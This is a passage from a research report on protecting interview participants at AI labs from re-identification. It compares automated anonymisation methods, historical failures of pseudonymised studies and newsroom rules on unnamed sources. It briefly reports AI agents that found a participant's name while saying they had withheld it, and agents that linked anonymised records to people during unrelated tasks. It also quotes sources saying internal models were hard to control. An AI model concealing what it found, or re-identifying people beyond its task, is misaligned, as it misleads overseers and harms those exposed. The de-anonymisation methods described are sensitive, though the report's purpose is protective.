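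Short quotations should be safer than these figures suggest, because a peer review is a written, technical text, while an interview study prints excerpts of speech that the researcher has selected. Longer texts are also easier to attribute. Desai and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 14% of short stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. A full transcript of an hour's conversation runs to several thousand words, so publishing it would reveal far more than publishing a page of quotations.

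An employer is better placed to identify a participant than any attacker in these experiments, because it holds years of internal messages from all its staff, including people who have never written anything in public. These messages are informal, so they may resemble interview speech more closely than papers do. They also record who attended which meeting, so an agent can check an interview's facts and style together. No study here has measured how well this would work, but on a small team even slight stylistic evidence can be enough to identify someone.

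Suppose *n* candidates are equally likely to have spoken a passage, and a comparison of style then makes one of them ten times as likely as each of the others. The probability that this person is the speaker is now 10/(*n* + 9).

| Candidates | Probability that the best match is the speaker |
|---|---|
| 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 0.01% |
| 40 safety staff | 20% |
| Team of 12 | 48% |
| Team of 3 | 83% |

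The same comparison is nearly enough to identify a speaker in the example lab's smallest team, though it is useless on a large forum. Naming a speaker's team therefore makes them easier to identify by their style, even if the quotation stays the same.

### How well automated anonymisation works

Masking or rewriting transcripts by hand takes weeks, so researchers have begun testing whether software can do it. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) anonymised 53 of the Anthropic interviews that an agent had already linked to a person or a small group. They anonymised each interview in several ways, then had three agents try to re-identify the participants. To measure how much meaning survived, they paired facts about the participant with findings from the interview and had a model judge how many of the 4,758 pairs a reader could still recover. The table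 shows the results for GPT-5.4-mini, the most successful of the three agents overall.

| Method | Re-identified, out of 53 | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names, dates and similar details | 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a model, with detailed instructions | 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite by a model, with brief instructions | 18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewrites, checked by a model that guesses personal details | 12 | 66.3% |
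| AURA, the researchers' own method | 7 | 76.1% |
| Random word changes, weak setting | 10 | 59.3% |
| Random word changes, strong setting | 0 | 0.0% |

The random word changes satisfy a form of differential privacy. At the strong setting, they protected everyone but made the text unreadable. Masking names kept nearly all the meaning but failed to protect three-quarters of the participants. The detailed instructions did worse than the brief ones because they required the model to change as little as possible.

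AURA first has an agent with web search try to identify the participant from the transcript. A model uses the result to list the kinds of detail that made identification possible, and another model rewrites the transcript until it can no longer infer those details. AURA then goes back to the original, replaces only the passages that had to change, and picks the least revealing of several versions. In an invented example, a physicist who detects weak fields with "tabletop interferometry" is described instead as someone who studies noise in sensitive measuring equipment.

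Nearly all the information lost in AURA's rewrites was about the participants themselves. The rewrites kept about 97% of the findings, such as when people trusted AI and when they checked its work. That suits a study of how professionals use software better than a study of lab safety, where a complaint about a shortened test carries more weight if readers know that the speaker ran the test. Human raters judged 87% of a sample of rewrites faithful to the original, so a researcher would still have to check every passage before quoting it.

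Wen and Li compared defences on 143 of their synthetic transcripts, with newer agents among the attackers. On average, attacks succeeded 75% of the time without any defence, 62% after software masked the names, and 46% when a model also paraphrased the text. Deleting the passages that a small, specially trained model had marked as identifying reduced the average to 35%, though the strongest agent still succeeded 56% of the time. Replacing true details with plausible false ones, which can also mislead honest readers, worked about as well as deletion on average, but several agents noticed the contradictions, dismissed them as transcription errors and still named the right person.

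Paraphrase also gives only partial protection against models that recognise authors. When Desai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Argon disguise the style of private peer reviews, the rates at which Argon and Opus 5.5 identified the reviewers fell from about 41% to 15%. The effect was smaller for stories and research papers, presumably because much of what identified their authors was content.

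The 2026 paper *Adaptive Text Anonymization* treats the choice between privacy and usefulness as a risk assessment that depends on what the text is for. In a study of lab staff, participants could lose their careers if identified, and readers rarely need a full transcript. It therefore makes sense for researchers to publish short excerpts they have reworded by hand, and to use software mainly to find risky details they have overlooked.

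### Testing a disguise before publication

Regulators ask publishers to imagine a "motivated intruder", and a researcher can run this exercise as an experiment with AI agents. The experiment needs a transcript whose speaker is known to the researcher and would not be harmed by being named. For example, a volunteer, perhaps a former lab employee, could give a practice interview about harmless events and agree to an attempt at identification. The researcher disguises the transcript exactly as in the real study and then has several agents try to name the volunteer.

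Synthetic transcripts can be made without interviewing anyone. Wen and Li had a model write transcripts from public facts about people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and then removed direct identifiers. Thirty raters could not tell these transcripts from real ones. Wen and Li have not released them, partly because the transcripts attribute invented opinions to real people.

Neither option simulates a colleague or an employer, who may know things a web search cannot find, such as what happened in a meeting. To simulate one, the researcher could invent a lab with 40 staff profiles, calendars and a few hundred internal messages, and have an agent decide which of the 40 gave a synthetic interview. This would put no real person at risk. The studies here did not try it, and the result would depend on how realistic the invented messages were, but it would show which details most help an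 insider identify the interviewee.

Several precautions make such a test more informative:

- Attack the transcript before and after disguising it. If agents cannot identify the speaker even from the original, the test says nothing about the disguise.
- Use several models and run each more than once, since the same agent may propose different people on different days.
- Read the agent's searches as well as its answer. When Wen and Li instructed agents to protect privacy, those that withheld a name had already found it in 37% of cases.
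- Count wrong names, because each one could direct suspicion at a real person.
- Keep the tester's own identity out of the software. Desai and colleagues saw a coding tool quote its user's email address when it named the author of a text which that user had written.

A small test can miss a large risk. If agents fail to name anyone in 20 transcripts, their true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Results also go out of date quickly. Fable 5.2 identified 55% of the ICML reviews, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. The researcher should repeat the test before each new publication.

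### Sending real transcripts to an outside model

Running this test on a real participant's transcript would itself put the participant at risk of being identified. As with commercial transcription tools, the provider might store the transcript, and might be the participant's employer. An agent with web search would also send clues about the participant to a search company. If the attack succeeded, a log would contain both the participant's name and the transcript, and the researcher may not be able to delete it.

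Agents can also re-identify people during ordinary analysis. Ko and colleagues gave agents an anonymised set of records, a second source that contained names, and a harmless task that did not mention identification. Claude 4.5 linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. Telling the agents to protect privacy reduced the linking but made them worse at the task. A researcher who wants an agent to sort interviews by theme should therefore not give it web access, a staff list or the study's correspondence.

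Open-weight models are safer to use because a researcher can run them on a computer that is not connected to the internet. AURA got its best results with open-weight models, but they relied on a list of risky details that an agent with web search had drawn up from the original transcript. With a fixed list of eight kinds of detail, such as age, occupation and location, the same model left 12 of the 53 participants identifiable instead of seven. The researcher can recover some of the lost protection by asking participants which details colleagues would recognise and adding those to the list by hand.

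## Published studies whose disguises failed

Readers were identifying people in published studies, despite researchers' disguises, long before AI agents could help them. In the best-known cases, they needed only a copy of the book and some acquaintance with the people in it. The researchers themselves had published the words that identified people. Other failures came from carelessness with stored data, as at Blind, or from legal orders, such as the subpoenas through which police in Northern Ireland obtained interviews held at Boston College.

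### Springdale and its officials

*Small Town in Mass Society*, by Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman, appeared in January 1958. It describes a rural community in New York State that the authors call Springdale, and argues that one man and his circle controlled it. Vidich had lived there for two and a half years as field director of a Cornell University research project.

Vidich recalled in his memoir *With a Critical Eye* (2009) that the project had promised residents it would report on them only in statistics. This promise conflicted with his job, which was to live in the town and analyse how it worked. The project could not use his chapters because they described people and institutions instead of giving figures. He and Bensman published them as a book, with pseudonyms for everyone in it.

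The pseudonyms failed because the book still gave people's official positions. In a town with one school principal, residents know who that is, whatever name a book uses. Within weeks, a local newspaper complained that anybody who knew the town could easily identify the people in the book, according to Contingent Magazine's *Academic Bureaucrats and Sensitive Townspeople* (2025).

Before publication, Urie Bronfenbrenner, who directed the Cornell project, objected to passages about the town's "invisible government", about how its leaders controlled the Polish community through an intermediary, and about individuals such as a minister whom the book called "radical" and a principal it called "a little too inhuman". Bronfenbrenner said he had let Vidich use the whole team's data on condition that Vidich remove the objectionable parts, and that Vidich had agreed. The journal *Human Organization*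 compared the book with Bronfenbrenner's written objections and found that in most cases Vidich had not made the changes.

Useem and Marx (1982) report in *Ethical dilemmas and political considerations* that residents' reactions ranged from resentment to bitter hostility. A regional newspaper interviewed members of the "invisible government" under their own names, which made them known well beyond the town. On the Fourth of July, masked residents rode through town in cars labelled with their pseudonyms, followed by an effigy of "The Author" bent over a load of manure. One town leader's family had often had the Vidichs over for dinner. More than fifty years later, the leader's son still remembered his father's face on "the day he was betrayed".

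One resident, whom the newspaper did not name, welcomed the book and said it had done more to fight apathy in the town than anything else in a long time. Contingent Magazine points out that reporters mostly quoted the powerful men the book had criticised, so it is hard to know how many others agreed.

Vidich writes that he had expected friends to feel betrayed but had refused to let this censor the analysis. In his view, a researcher can serve a "scientific ethic" or a "social-contractual ethic", but not both. He had a point about the central finding, since nobody can explain who runs a small town without describing its officials, which a table of statistics would not do. But the finding did not depend on calling the principal inhuman. For Useem and Marx, the most obvious precaution is to delete embarrassing details that have little to do with a study's main theme. Once the researchers knew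 they could not keep to statistics, they could also have told the officials that neighbours would recognise them and asked for their consent again.

Some people at frontier labs are as easy to identify as a school principal, such as the head of a safety team or the executive who approves a launch. If a study describes what they decided, their colleagues will recognize them however it is worded. A researcher should either interview them on the record or let them approve every passage that mentions their role.

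### An Irish village and its composites

In 1974 the anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes moved to a village in County Kerry, to which she gave the pseudonym Ballybran. Her book about it, *Saints, Scholars, and Schizophrenics*, traced mental illness partly to family life, isolation and the distance between men and women. Villagers had trusted her with what she calls some of the "darkest secrets" of their souls. To protect them, she combined several people's traits into composite characters that she thought "would defy any attempts at labeling or identification".

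The composite characters in Scheper-Hughes (2001), *Saints, Scholars, and Schizophrenics*, did not stop villagers from recognising themselves. A preface reprinted in this anniversary edition describes her return in 1981, when a villager told her that everyone had pored over the book until they found pieces of themselves. One person had found their own words given to an invented character, and had since memorised "some of my best lines". The composites had kept what people said and changed who said it. The same villager complained of having "some other blackguard's heart" beating in their chest, because the composites had also given people each other's traits.

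People nearly always recognise their own words, and this alone reveals nothing to anyone else. The greater harm came when neighbours recognised them too. One woman had given up a man her family disapproved of to look after her widowed father and her brothers, and the parish had thought this the right, Christian thing to do. After the book came out, people began to pity her, and some wondered whether she was too attached to the men at home. Everyone already knew what she had done, but the book gave them a new and less flattering explanation. Changing her age or the number of her brothers would hardly have helped, because neighbours could recognise her from the choice itself.

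When Scheper-Hughes protested that she had revealed only what the whole village already knew, she was told that whispering something by the fire was quite different from seeing it in print. The villagers were angrier that they could now read about each other's pain than that strangers could read about it. Most people denied owning the book, but friends estimated that forty or fifty copies were circulating in the parish, and these did more damage than all the copies in university libraries.

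The book also did some good. Villagers formed an association to look after old people who lived alone, partly to keep them out of hospital. Two married women who had been friends for years talked about their family problems for the first time, since these were now "part of the public record".

Scheper-Hughes returned in the summer of 1999, hoping for a reconciliation, but was expelled from the village, according to the abstract of *Ire in Ireland* (Scheper-Hughes, 2000). In the 2001 preface, she describes some villagers as intimidated into going along with the expulsion against their better judgement. It happened 25 years after the fieldwork, far longer than any researcher would delay a study of an AI lab.

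She could have prevented some of the harm by showing each person the passages based on their words and asking who else would recognise them. Paraphrasing the most memorable lines would have made the writing less vivid but left most of the argument intact. Neither step would have addressed complaints about how she portrayed the village as a whole. Her doubts about its official status as an Irish-speaking area, for example, hurt people she had never quoted. A lab's safety team might likewise be hurt by a study that called it timid, however well the researcher disguised its members.

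### Middletown and Doc

In a 1937 book, Robert and Helen Lynd called a small city in Indiana "Middletown" and its most powerful family the "X Family". Any resident would have recognized the family at once from details in the book that Useem and Marx recount. The family made glass fruit jars, one member chaired the board of a bank, another headed the school board, and the town had an X Store and an X State Teachers College.

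The Lynds replaced the surname with X everywhere it appeared, as most researchers would, but readers could still see that the family, the shop and the college shared a name. The consistent label let them collect facts about the family, as a fixed participant number would. Different labels would have hidden the connection, but also some of the evidence for how far one family's influence reached. About thirty years later, the New York Times named the city and the family and printed a photograph of a family member.

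William Foote Whyte's *Street Corner Society* follows a gang in an Italian neighbourhood. The gang's members could easily recognise themselves and their leader, "Doc", in the book. Doc was both proud of the book and embarrassed by it, and he discouraged his friends from looking for it in the library. His mixed feelings suggest that not every participant wants complete anonymity, but he may not have wanted the neighbourhood to read what he had told an outsider.

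Insiders can also reveal identities to strangers. Useem and Marx repeat a story about a sociologist who returned to a town he had written about and found that somebody had pencilled the real names beside the pseudonyms in the library's copy, where any borrower could see them. Researchers spread identities too. According to Useem and Marx, the identity of a disguised town often passes as professional gossip until nearly everyone in the field knows it. People who study AI labs also form a small field, and many of them have friends at the labs. They can refuse to tell colleagues which lab a study describes without losing any evidence.

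### The Facebook cohort

In one well-known case, a stranger made the identification. In 2008 a team of sociologists released a dataset of Facebook profiles, introduced in *Tastes, ties, and time* (Lewis, Kaufman and colleagues, 2008). In its announcement, also titled *Tastes, Ties, and Time*, the Berkman Center promised virtually all the information on about 1,700 profiles, covering an entire cohort of students at "an anonymous, northeastern American university". The first release covered the students' first year, and three more were to follow.

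The team had taken some steps to protect the students' privacy. Harvard's ethics board and Facebook had approved the research, though the students had not given informed consent, according to Bit by Bit's *Tastes, Ties, and Time*. Within days, outsiders had identified the university as Harvard.

*But the data is already public* (Zimmer, 2010) describes how the privacy scholar Michael Zimmer identified the college where a study's data came from without opening the data. He used only the project's codebook, which explains what each column of the dataset means, and public comments about the project to narrow the possibilities to 13 universities and then to Harvard College. Four of the study's five authors worked at Harvard, which might have made it many readers' first guess.

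Identifying a student's college makes it much easier to identify the student. If all 13 universities had cohorts of 1,700, knowing the college would have narrowed about 22,000 candidates to 1,700, a gain of 3.7 bits. Picking out one student would take another 10.7 bits, and a Facebook profile can supply many of them. For example, a trait shared by one student in a thousand would leave about two people. The dataset also covered the whole cohort, so anyone who knew that a student was in the cohort would know that the dataset included that student's record.

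Zimmer (2011) notes in *Harvard's Privacy Meltdown* that the Chronicle of Higher Education later found a Harvard student who was presumably in the dataset. This shows only that the student belonged to the cohort, since a journalist could find such a person without matching anyone to a record. Parry's Chronicle report, also titled *Harvard's Privacy Meltdown*, describes how the project "began to unravel" once Zimmer had shown where the data came from. The clearest loss was to research, because the dataset was taken offline and other researchers can no longer use it.

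The team could have asked the students for consent, released the codebook only to vetted researchers, or published a sample instead of the full cohort. It could also have asked an outsider to guess the university from the documentation alone, which would have taken a few days and put no student at risk.

Like a codebook, a published questionnaire may reveal which lab took part in a survey, even without the answers, if it lists named offices or uses one company's job levels. The researcher can replace these with general categories in the published version. Another team would then need to request the original, under a confidentiality agreement, to repeat the survey exactly.

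### Two technology companies

Studies of technology companies are closer to research on AI labs, and some disguise the company poorly. For *The Conversational Firm* (2016), Catherine Turco spent ten months inside a software company she calls TechCo. She sat in on hundreds of meetings and interviewed 76 employees, according to MIT Sloan's *A look inside a “conversational firm”*.

*The Conversational Firm* gives the company it studies the pseudonym TechCo but keeps much of the company's private language. Spinuzzi's (2026) review, *Reading:: The conversational firm*, mentions the slogan "Use good judgment" (which staff shortened to UGJ), a "culture deck" that set out the company's values, and "mystery dinners" where new employees met people from other teams. The review also describes TechCo as a fast-growing social media marketing company that at first had no human resources department. Employees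 would recognise the company from almost any of these details, and an outsider who had seen the slogan elsewhere might too.

Removing the slogan would have weakened the book, because Turco analyses how it affected employees. Management told them to use their judgement but kept the right to overrule them, and some censored themselves as a result. A paraphrase such as "be sensible" would have preserved the argument, but readers could not have judged whether the company's own words supported her interpretation.

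Gideon Kunda's *Engineering Culture* (1992) calls the company it studies "Tech". Talking About Organizations' *Engineered Culture and Normative Control* describes the company as a high-tech firm that grew from a couple of hundred employees to tens of thousands and tried to teach all of them its founding values. Probably few companies of the 1980s had grown like that. But Kunda could hardly have left the growth out, because it explains why managers thought they needed to teach the culture.

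These books are weaker evidence than the village studies. Spinuzzi and MIT Sloan both discuss TechCo without naming it, and Talking About Organizations introduces Kunda's company by its pseudonym. The books do show how much identifying detail a disguise can leave visible. Even when everyone knows which company a book describes, the disguise may not have failed, because the author or the company may have agreed to reveal the name. Scheper-Hughes, for instance, eventually published her village's real name herself.

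Knowing the company would not reveal which 76 people Turco interviewed. Ordinary employees would still be hard to tell apart from their colleagues, but the executives who defined the official culture could be identified by their positions, as Springdale's officials were.

A pseudonym protects a frontier lab even less than it protects a software company. Field and colleagues counted five frontier labs, so a reader who sees "a frontier lab" needs only 2.3 bits of information to identify it. A remark that the lab belongs to a larger company, or that it began as a non-profit, may be enough. Anyone who studies a single lab should therefore assume that readers will identify it, and check that participants would still be safe.

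If a disguise is likely to fail, there is a case for naming the lab. Jerolmack and Murphy (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemmas and Social Scientific Trade-offs of Masking in Ethnography*, argue that masking can stop social scientists from building on each other's work. But a lab that would admit a researcher if it were given a pseudonym may refuse if it will be named.

### Why a failure at a lab might stay hidden

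None of these studies involved employees of a frontier AI lab. Even if no failure involving lab employees ever became public, that would be weak evidence that participants had been safe.

These failures are known because someone wanted to talk about them. Springdale's residents wanted to shame the author, and used a local newspaper and a parade to do it. The villagers of Ballybran told Scheper-Hughes to her face what they thought. Zimmer studied privacy, so he had a reason to publish his finding that a dataset was badly disguised. A manager who recognises a critic in a study has no comparable reason to speak up. Doing so would draw attention to the criticism, might invite a claim of retaliation and would teach other employees to be more careful.

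A participant who loses a project after a study appears can rarely tell whether the study was the cause, and complaining would confirm that they took part. The researcher, who has often deleted the participant's contact details by then, does not hear about the loss.

Suppose managers had identified a participant in each of ten lab studies, and each case independently had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that outsiders would hear of none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Researchers would be more likely to learn of such cases if they gave participants an anonymous way to report, after publication, whether anyone had identified them and from which details. Later studies could then avoid the same mistake, though this would not undo the harm to those already identified.

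### Recognition by insiders and identification by strangers

| Study | What gave people away | Who saw through it | What would have helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springdale | Offices that only one person held | Residents, then newspaper readers | Cutting needless judgements; new consent from officials |
| Ballybran | Remembered phrases and life choices | The speakers and their neighbours | Letting each person check their own passages |
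| Middletown | One label for a family, a shop and a college | Residents, then a national newspaper | Separate labels, or the family's consent |
| Facebook cohort | The codebook and public comments | A privacy scholar | Restricted access; a test of the documentation |

Residents of the towns already knew which place the book described and went straight to identifying the people in it. Zimmer, a stranger, started by identifying the place and would have needed more information to identify a person. Hiding the name of a town or a company therefore slows down only strangers, and it may do harm if it makes the researcher feel free to print more about each person.

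Jerolmack and Murphy question whether masking fulfills the ethical duty that researchers usually cite to justify it. In a related talk, *The Ethics of Naming and the Perils of Masking in Ethnography*, Jerolmack says that masking often fails to give participants the promised protection, and that they may care more about how a researcher portrays them than about whether they are named. Both village studies support this. In 1982 the son of one of Springdale's leaders invited Vidich to come back and study the town again. He thought the book was accurate, except that it attributed what people did for the community to selfishness. In Ballybran, villagers asked why Scheper-Hughes could not have overlooked their "warts". Discussing the draft with residents might have addressed these complaints, which a stronger disguise would not have done.

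In the villages of Springdale and Ballybran, the angry readers were mostly the people described, and they directed their anger at the author. In a lab, the angriest reader may be a manager whom a participant has criticised and who can punish that participant. A researcher with limited time should therefore first remove the details that would let this manager identify the participant, before worrying about whether strangers can identify the company.

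## How journalists vouch for unnamed sources, and what researchers can borrow

When researchers remove details to protect a participant, they also give readers less reason to believe that participant. News organisations face the same problem when they publish information from unnamed sources, and several have written rules for it. Researchers can copy some of these rules almost unchanged, but others would expose lab staff.

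Journalists usually call unnamed sources "anonymous", but as Potter points out in *Everything-but-the-kitchen-sink*, the reporter nearly always knows who the source is and withholds the name only from readers. Researchers call this confidentiality. Potter's example of a truly anonymous source is whoever sent the New York Times an unmarked package containing parts of Donald Trump's tax returns.

### What newsrooms require

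The table compares the rules on unnamed sources in Reuters' *Standards & Values*, statements by the Associated Press (2024), and a New York Times memo that Poynter (2016) printed in full. The last row gives advice from *Anonymous Sources*, by the American Society of Professional Journalists.

| | When a reporter may withhold a name | Who else is involved | Corroboration | What readers learn about the source |
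|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | For vital information, not opinion, that is available no other way | A news manager must know the name | Normally more than one source | Position, reason for anonymity and, where relevant, motive |
| Reuters | For information of market or public interest that nobody will give on the record | A supervisor can ask for the name on editorial grounds | Two or more sources preferred; special authorisation for one | As much context and detail as possible |
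| New York Times, 2016 | As a last resort, for newsworthy and reliable information | At least one editor must know the name | Ideally, unless the source has first-hand knowledge | As far as possible, motive and how the source knows |
| Society of Professional Journalists | When an important story cannot appear otherwise | A supervisor must approve taking information off the record | Several sources, or public records | As much as possible without pointing to the person |

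The Times wrote its memo after unnamed sources misled it. In July 2015 it reported that the Justice Department was starting a criminal investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails, and later had to back away from the claim. Under the new rules, one of the paper's three most senior editors had to approve any story whose main point rested entirely on unnamed sources, in a conversation devoted to that decision. A department head or deputy had to approve every other use. Within a few months the Times's standards editor reported a fall of around 30% in anonymous sourcing, according to VOA. The fall shows that the approvals discouraged reporters from using unnamed sources, but it doesn't show that the remaining stories were more accurate.

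Under these rules, a reporter can't promise a source that nobody else will learn their name. At Reuters, the source's agreement is with the agency, not the reporter. At the Associated Press, the manager who learns the name has the same duty as the reporter to keep it secret. RTDNA's *Using Confidential Sources*, a guide for broadcast journalists, advises reporters to warn sources that others in the newsroom may have to know. Researchers should likewise tell participants about everyone who will handle names or recordings, including transcribers and students.

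Newsrooms also try to tell readers why a source wants anonymity. In 2010 the Times's standards editor, Philip Corbett, suggested specific explanations such as "out of fear of retaliation from X", according to iMediaEthics' *Leaked memo from NY Times reminds staff of anonymous source policy*. If a reporter could say only that the source was unwilling to be named, Corbett preferred to leave the explanation out, Columbia Journalism Review reported. In a study of AI lab staff, a reason attached to one quotation could identify the speaker, for example if only one member of a team depends on a work visa. The researcher can instead give the main reasons once for all participants.

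A source's motives are harder to report safely. The Society of Professional Journalists warns of sources who want to settle a score or undermine a rival. If a source in a lab study criticized a manager after recently losing a promotion to them, readers would want to know, but printing this would identify the source to everyone on the team. The researcher can ask about such conflicts in private, look for another witness who has none, and leave out the accusation if it has no other source.

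### Terms for what a reporter may publish

The Associated Press defines four kinds of agreement between a reporter and a source. The last column shows how the same invented statement might reach readers under each.

| Term | Associated Press definition | What might appear |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | The reporter can use the information and name the source | "Maria Lind, who runs the evaluation team, said managers had halved the time for testing" |
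| Background | The reporter can publish it on terms agreed with the source, usually a description of their position without a name | "A member of the safety staff said managers had halved the time for testing" |
| Deep background | The reporter can use the information but cannot attribute it to anyone | "Managers had halved the time for testing" |
| Off the record | The reporter cannot publish the information | Nothing, unless the reporter gets it elsewhere |

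Not everyone uses the terms this way. The Society of Professional Journalists lists three things people may mean by "off the record": the reporter can never use the information, the reporter can use it once another source or a public record confirms it, or the reporter can use it without naming the source. An employee who means the first and a reporter who means the third could finish a conversation without noticing that they disagree. Even an Associated Press reporter who follows the definition strictly may take off-the-record information to other people and try to get it on the record from them.

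The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* recommends using plain language instead of terms such as "background", and agreeing with the source on the exact words that will describe them. Researchers can adopt this advice unchanged. A participant learns far more from "I will call you 'a member of the safety staff' and will not name your lab" than from "background" or "anonymous".

The agreement should also say how long confidentiality lasts. In October 2026, journalists began arguing over whether such promises continue after a source dies, after the reporter Bob Woodward decided to name confidential sources in a forthcoming memoir, according to Political Wire's *Woodward's Source Spill* (2026). A lab employee might assume that a promise of confidentiality is permanent, while a researcher might see no harm in naming them in a history of the field thirty years later. The participant's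 friends, who may have helped them or also spoken to the researcher, could still be working in AI at that point.

### What readers learn from reports on AI labs

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) attributes this to "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates". It also quotes "one researcher" and cites sources "inside and outside those companies". A reporter could have used a narrower phrase, such as "a person on the team". The table compares how much a reader learns from each wording and how many people at the example lab, which has 40 safety staff, could fit it.

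| Wording | What the reader learns | What remains unclear | Who could fit at the example lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One researcher" | A single person who does research said it | Their employer and whether they have seen the models | Any of the 40, if all do research |
| "A person on the team" | The speaker works with the people concerned | Whether they saw the event or heard about it | 18, 12, 7 or 3 people |
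| "People familiar with the debates" | At least two people know something about the debates | Whether they took part, read messages or heard from a friend | The 40, plus an unknown number outside the team |

How much readers need to know about a source depends on what the source claims. The researcher Mills quotes predicted that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully". Someone who has never worked at a lab could make that argument, and readers can judge it without knowing who did. But Mills's sources also said that the unreleased models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Only someone with access to the tests, or to people who ran them, could know this. Readers need to know how the source learned it, but the more precisely the reporter explains this, the fewer employees fit the description. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's model wording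 for a bankruptcy story, "a person who read the board meeting minutes and saw the filing", is convincing because it specifies what the source saw, but that detail would be dangerous at a company where six people receive the minutes.

Two dozen sources are enough to establish that a serious debate is taking place, especially if they work in different teams, but not to show what share of employees hold each opinion. Anthropic alone employs thousands of people, some of Mills's sources worked for neither company, and people who agree to talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues. A survey could estimate the share, though with less detail about what people fear.

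Alongside the unnamed accounts, Mills also included statements that readers can check. The article quotes public posts by OpenAI's chief executive and Anthropic's head of alignment, as well as replies from both companies. Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned delaying the initial training of a recent model to allow more security work, which makes the sources' account of internal concern more believable without exposing any of them. Researchers studying labs can use safety reports, court filings and resignation letters in the same way.

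Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI and its effects around the world, gives totals for its sources. The book draws on "over 300 interviews with around 260 people" and a large collection of correspondence and documents (quoted in C-VILLE Weekly, *Karen Hao’s new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence*). About 90 of those people were current or former OpenAI staff, and another 40 came from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Scale AI (Hendrix, 2025, *Decolonizing the Future*, an interview with Hao). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would not speak to her.

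These totals reveal almost nothing about any one employee, since 90 is a small fraction of the people who have ever worked at OpenAI. They also give readers good reason to think that Hao heard more than one faction's version of events. But readers can't tell from a total for the whole book whether a particular scene rests on five witnesses or one. Researchers studying AI labs could add a count for each main finding, and separate the participants who saw an event from those who only heard about it.

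### Where the two professions part

The Associated Press and Reuters forbid opinion from unnamed sources, and the Times memo says that sources who demand anonymity give up the chance to have their speculation or interpretation reported. By these standards, the prediction that Mills quoted should not have appeared without a name. Research on safety culture, however, consists largely of opinions, such as whether staff trust their managers or expect punishment for objecting. One unnamed employee's belief that a manager hides bad news is weak evidence about the manager, but if 30 of the 40 safety staff believe it, that is a finding about the lab even if they are wrong, because the belief will affect how they act.

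The Times told reporters to paraphrase unnamed sources wherever the substance was newsworthy, to keep colourful remarks from passing as news. It made an exception for ordinary people describing difficult experiences, such as immigrants who had dealt with smugglers. Interview research is closer to that exception than to political reporting.

Journalists need specific new facts, and often need each source for only one of them. The Associated Press therefore asks for a description of the source, such as "a senior official in the agency directly involved in the discussions" (*When is it OK to use anonymous sources*). Researchers look for patterns across many accounts, so they can usually leave out a speaker's position if enough other people describe the same thing.

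Academic researchers also usually answer to an ethics board, which reviews in advance how a study will treat its participants. This partly explains why journalists and researchers disagree about letting people approve their own words. The Associated Press does not allow it, and Reuters resists it because a source might retract or soften a quotation to their own advantage. Researchers need participants' approval to catch identifying details, but Reuters' worry is still reasonable, because a participant who has made peace with a manager since the interview might delete a true and important account.

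The Associated Press bans several of the masking techniques that researchers use, including pseudonyms, composite characters and fictional ages, places or dates. Reuters forbids its journalists to write "sources" when they have only one. A researcher who splits one person's quotations between two invented names creates the same false impression of multiple sources. Journalists have nowhere to explain such changes as researchers can, because news readers seldom see a methods section.

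Two smaller newsroom rules cover anonymous sources who also appear in the text by name. The Associated Press does not let a reporter write that somebody declined to comment if the same story quotes that person anonymously. The rule is honest, but if a study followed it and listed every manager who refused an interview, readers could guess that the managers missing from the list had agreed to one. Researchers should give only the number of refusals. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative advises reporters to keep the right to name a source elsewhere in a story, for example among the passengers on a president's trip, because leaving the source out could draw attention to them. If a lab study names people who wrote a published safety report, it should name all of them, including any who gave interviews.

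A criticised manager cannot easily answer an unnamed critic, and the Associated Press requires its reporters to make a real effort to get a response from anyone a story portrays negatively. Researchers often skip this step. After participants have approved their quotations, researchers could send the lab a short list of claims, in the vaguest wording they plan to publish. The lab might correct a misunderstanding, but it would also learn what staff had been talking about and could start trying to identify the participants before the study appeared.

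### The case against masking

Readers can sometimes check a news story themselves, because it names the company and the event even when it hides the source. Ethnographers, who study people by spending long periods among them, traditionally hide the place as well. In a conversation with Colin Jerolmack about their studies of two small towns, published as *Ethnographic masking in an era of data transparency*, Murphy says this habit has become almost a ritual.

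Jerolmack and Murphy dispute the assumption that masking does no harm to science. A pseudonym implies that the particular place does not matter, when its details may explain the result. The name "Middletown" encourages people to read a study of one Indiana city as if it described the typical American town. A study of "a frontier lab" would similarly encourage readers to apply its findings to all frontier labs, although one lab may belong to a much larger company and another may have promised investors a launch date.

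*The Ethics of Naming and the Perils of Masking in Ethnography* argues that masking also stops other researchers from revisiting a site, makes claims hard to falsify and blocks comparison between studies. Suppose one study finds that staff at an unnamed lab feel free to object, and another finds that staff at an unnamed lab are afraid to. The studies may cover different labs, or the same lab before and after a change of leadership, or one of them may be wrong. Readers can't tell which, so they learn little more from both studies than from either alone, and they have to trust each ethnographer simply because the ethnographer was there. If masking also fails to hide participants from their colleagues, as it did in Springdale and Ballybran, participants have gained little to offset these losses.

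The argument is strong against hiding a place by habit, but much weaker against hiding a person who could lose their job. An employee who knows that their manager will read their name may give a guarded answer, and that answer doesn't become better evidence if a critic can call the employee and hear it again. An employer can also pressure a named participant to retract a statement, and the critic would then have no way to know whether the retraction was sincere.

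Revisits are also less useful at an AI lab than in a town. Labs grow and reorganise so quickly that a researcher who returns after three years will meet a largely different workforce, and may find that the team no longer exists. If they knew the lab's name, they could still compare the study with the safety reports and test results the lab published at the time.

Some scholars also argue that ethnography should not have to meet the same tests as an experiment. Jerolmack (2024), an editorial on ethnography and open science, refers to proposals for judging rigour by criteria suited to the interpretive aims of qualitative research. By such criteria, a reader can partly judge an interview study from its text, for instance by whether it presents people who disagree and explains why they do. These criteria can expose shallow work, but a careful fabricator could satisfy them.

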